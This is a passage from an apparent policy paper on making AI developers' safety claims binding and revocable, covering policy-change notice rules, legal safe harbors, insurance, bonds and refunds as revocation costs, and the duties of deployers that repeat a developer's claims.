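Frequent revision is a problem even when each change is reasonable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. A safety claim that referred to "our policy" could have changed meaning four times in that period. One update clarified that a threshold about doubling the rate of AI progress meant progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy, but a claim tied to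 the threshold would have needed a different measurement under each reading.

SB 53 lets a developer explain a change up to 30 days after making it, which is too late for a bound claim. A better rule would let a company tighten a condition at once but loosen it only after 90 days' public notice. A company that expected to fail its condition would then still face about 12 more weekly tests under it. If its filter had a true miss rate of 3%, the filter would have less than a 1% chance of passing all of them under the 10-miss rule. The notice should also list each change and whether it makes the condition stricter or looser, as Zhu proposes for safety frameworks, because a company can explain in general terms why it revised its rules without disclosing what it revised.

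### Whether legal risk makes companies less candid

Critics of binding can argue that it encourages silence by punishing the most open companies, since precise claims are easier to sue over. Securities law provides good evidence for this. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies that faced 827 shareholder lawsuits over their disclosures and found that the companies gave investors less information after being sued.

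The usual reply is to offer a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, but it may need to be much clearer than the existing US one before lawyers stop advising silence. Since 1995, US law has protected many company forecasts if the company labels them as forecasts and includes meaningful warnings. The companies Rogers and Van Buskirk studied already had that protection and still cut back on disclosure.

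Congress tried a stronger version in 1998, when companies were reluctant to discuss whether their computers would keep working in the year 2000. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act protected a company's statements on the subject even if they turned out to be wrong, unless the company had known they were false, meant to deceive people or been reckless about the truth.

A safe harbor for bound AI claims could protect a company that had evidence when it made the claim, kept its monitor running and revoked the claim on time. It should not protect a company that knew the condition had been met and left the claim up. In the model, the safe harbor would make C, the company's cost if the claim is revoked, more predictable. Suppose a company has agreed to refunds worth 15 if the filter claim lapses under the 8-miss rule. Under that rule, a company with a sound claim will bind it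 only if C is at most about 22. If revocation also brings lawsuits that cost 10 on average, C rises to 25 and the company would rather not bind. Without the lawsuits, C is 15 again, which is still enough to deter companies with unsound claims.

If companies that revoke a safety claim get a legal safe harbor, people harmed by a false claim might lose their right to compensation. A narrower safe harbor could protect the company only from the argument that revoking a claim proves the claim was deceptive. People injured by the product could still sue over the injury.

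### What could make revocation costly

Losing the claim can itself hurt a developer, because customers may leave. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) describes an earlier model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep their quality high to protect future profits. The prospect of future profits gives an established developer a strong reason to be careful, but it has little effect on a company that expects to close next year or whose customers can't easily switch. Where reputation isn't enough, several other arrangements could supply C.

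| Source of C | Does it exist? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and cancellation rights | Yes, in ordinary contracts | Customers who depend on a product may stay anyway |
| Performance guarantees | Yes, in cybersecurity and for some AI products | Exclusions can leave little covered |
| AI insurance | Yes, but the market is young | The insurer, not the developer, pays for the failure |
| Posted bonds | In mining and other industries, but only a proposal for AI safety claims | They tie up money, which is hardest on small companies |
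| Procurement terms | Partly, since false claims to government buyers carry penalties | A buyer must ask for the terms and check them |
| Regulators' penalties | Yes | They come late and only after an investigation |

Refunds are the simplest penalty. They also go to the customers whom the claim misled, unlike the cost of education in Spence's signaling example, which benefits nobody. A right to cancel is a weaker penalty. When the FTC made Evolv let certain schools cancel their contracts, nearly all of them stayed, so it cost the company very little.

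Performance guarantees work best when failure is easy to observe. CrowdStrike, for example, promises customers of one of its security services up to $1 million toward the costs of a breach. An AI developer could promise a fixed payment if its filter fails a weekly test. That would be easier to administer because nobody would have to prove a loss.

Insurance can back such a promise. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover for losses from AI errors, with insurers at Lloyd's of London underwriting it. According to Armilla, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. That is close to a revocation condition, because it compares later performance with a stated level. Other insurers are moving to exclude AI risks. Since January 2026, standard US policy forms have included optional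 wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover.

Binding a claim can still signal that it is sound when insurance covers C, but only if the insurer can tell a good filter from a bad one. With a C of 50, a fair yearly premium under the 10-miss rule would be about 3 for a company with a sound claim and nearly 50 for one with an unsound claim. If binding earns 10, only the company with the sound claim will buy the policy. If the insurer charges everybody the same price, an insured company's decision to bind its claim no longer shows that the claim is sound. Insurers therefore have a reason to test products before selling a policy, but they should not decide afterward whether the condition has been met, because they would be the ones paying.

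A bond addresses the risk that a company promises more than it can pay. Air AI, for example, could repay only a tiny fraction of what its customers lost. US coal companies must post a bond before mining, so that there is money to restore the land if they go bankrupt. An AI company could similarly place money with a third party, which would pay customers if the claim lapsed.

The drawback is the cost of setting the money aside. Suppose the company posts a bond of 100 and tying up the money costs 8% a year, or 8. False alarms under the 10-miss rule add an expected loss of nearly 6. The total exceeds the 10 that the claim earns, so even an honest company would refuse to post the bond. A company with good credit could pay a guarantor a small yearly fee instead, but a start-up might have to put up the whole amount. Large bonds would therefore favor established developers over small ones with equally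 good products.

Large buyers could raise both B and C. If a government or hospital chain bought only filters with a claim in force, binding a claim would earn the developer a contract, which it could lose if the claim were revoked. In the US, a supplier that knowingly makes false claims to get federal money can already owe three times the government's loss, but someone has to prove what the supplier knew. A contract that reduced payment whenever a claim lapsed would not require that proof.

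Even large-looking penalties from regulators have a low expected cost if developers are unlikely to pay them. If a developer expects a 10% chance of paying SB 53's maximum of $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000, which is trivial compared with the revenue of any company the penalty covers. The most effective sanction in the earlier examples may have been Google's decision to stop trusting Entrust's new certificates, because it took away the product's value. A similar sanction for AI safety claims would require a buyer, insurer or registry with comparable influence.

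### Companies that repeat a supplier's claim

Many people use an AI model through a deployer, a company or institution that builds the model into its own service. A hospital might write on its website that its chatbot "blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests" because the developer said so. The hospital is then making its own public claim, but it did not run the test, can't see the monitor and may not notice when the developer's claim lapses.

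The claim may never have covered the hospital's chatbot. In the worked example, the claim's scope was English text in the developer's public chat product. A chatbot that the hospital builds on the same model, with its own instructions, is outside that scope because it is a different product and its patients speak Spanish. The hospital would need to have its own version tested or get a claim from the developer that covers it.

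US law puts some responsibility for a claim on both the developer that makes it and the customers that repeat it. Fleischaker notes that the FTC applies the same evidence requirements to claims made to businesses as to those made to consumers, and has charged vendors that supplied deceptive marketing material for others to use. A developer can therefore be liable for a sales pitch that its customers repeat. The customers have their own duty too, since a company that advertises a claim in the present tense needs evidence that still supports it.

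Government promises have often ignored the different roles of developers and deployers. Wang and colleagues criticize the White House commitments for setting the same requirements for companies that build models and companies that mainly use them, and recommend writing commitments for each layer of the supply chain. For bound claims, the developer should run the monitor and announce the revocation, and the deployer should tell its users.

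A developer could promise by contract to notify every business customer within 24 hours of a revocation, and each customer could promise the same to anyone it supplies. Without these promises, a hospital that bought its chatbot from a reseller might never learn of the revocation, because the developer may not know that the hospital exists. A simpler method is for the hospital's website to display the claim's live status from a public registry instead of a copy of the text. The claim would then change on the hospital's page and the developer's at the same time.

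Deployers have more to lose from false alarms than developers do. In the worked example, the developer refunds a month's fee, but the hospital may have to switch off its chatbot, answer more calls and explain the change to patients. The hospital would probably prefer a rule that suspends a claim first and revokes it only after a second test. A patient who could be harmed by a bad filter might want the chatbot switched off at the first warning, but patients usually aren't party to the contract.

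Some deployers may prefer not to be told that a safety claim has been revoked. A hospital that receives the notice must act or risk misleading its patients, while one that never received it can say it relied on its supplier in good faith. The Year 2000 act dealt with a similar problem by protecting companies that repeated someone else's statement, if they identified the source and made clear that they were passing it on. A rule for AI could give deployers the same protection only while they are signed up to receive revocation notices.
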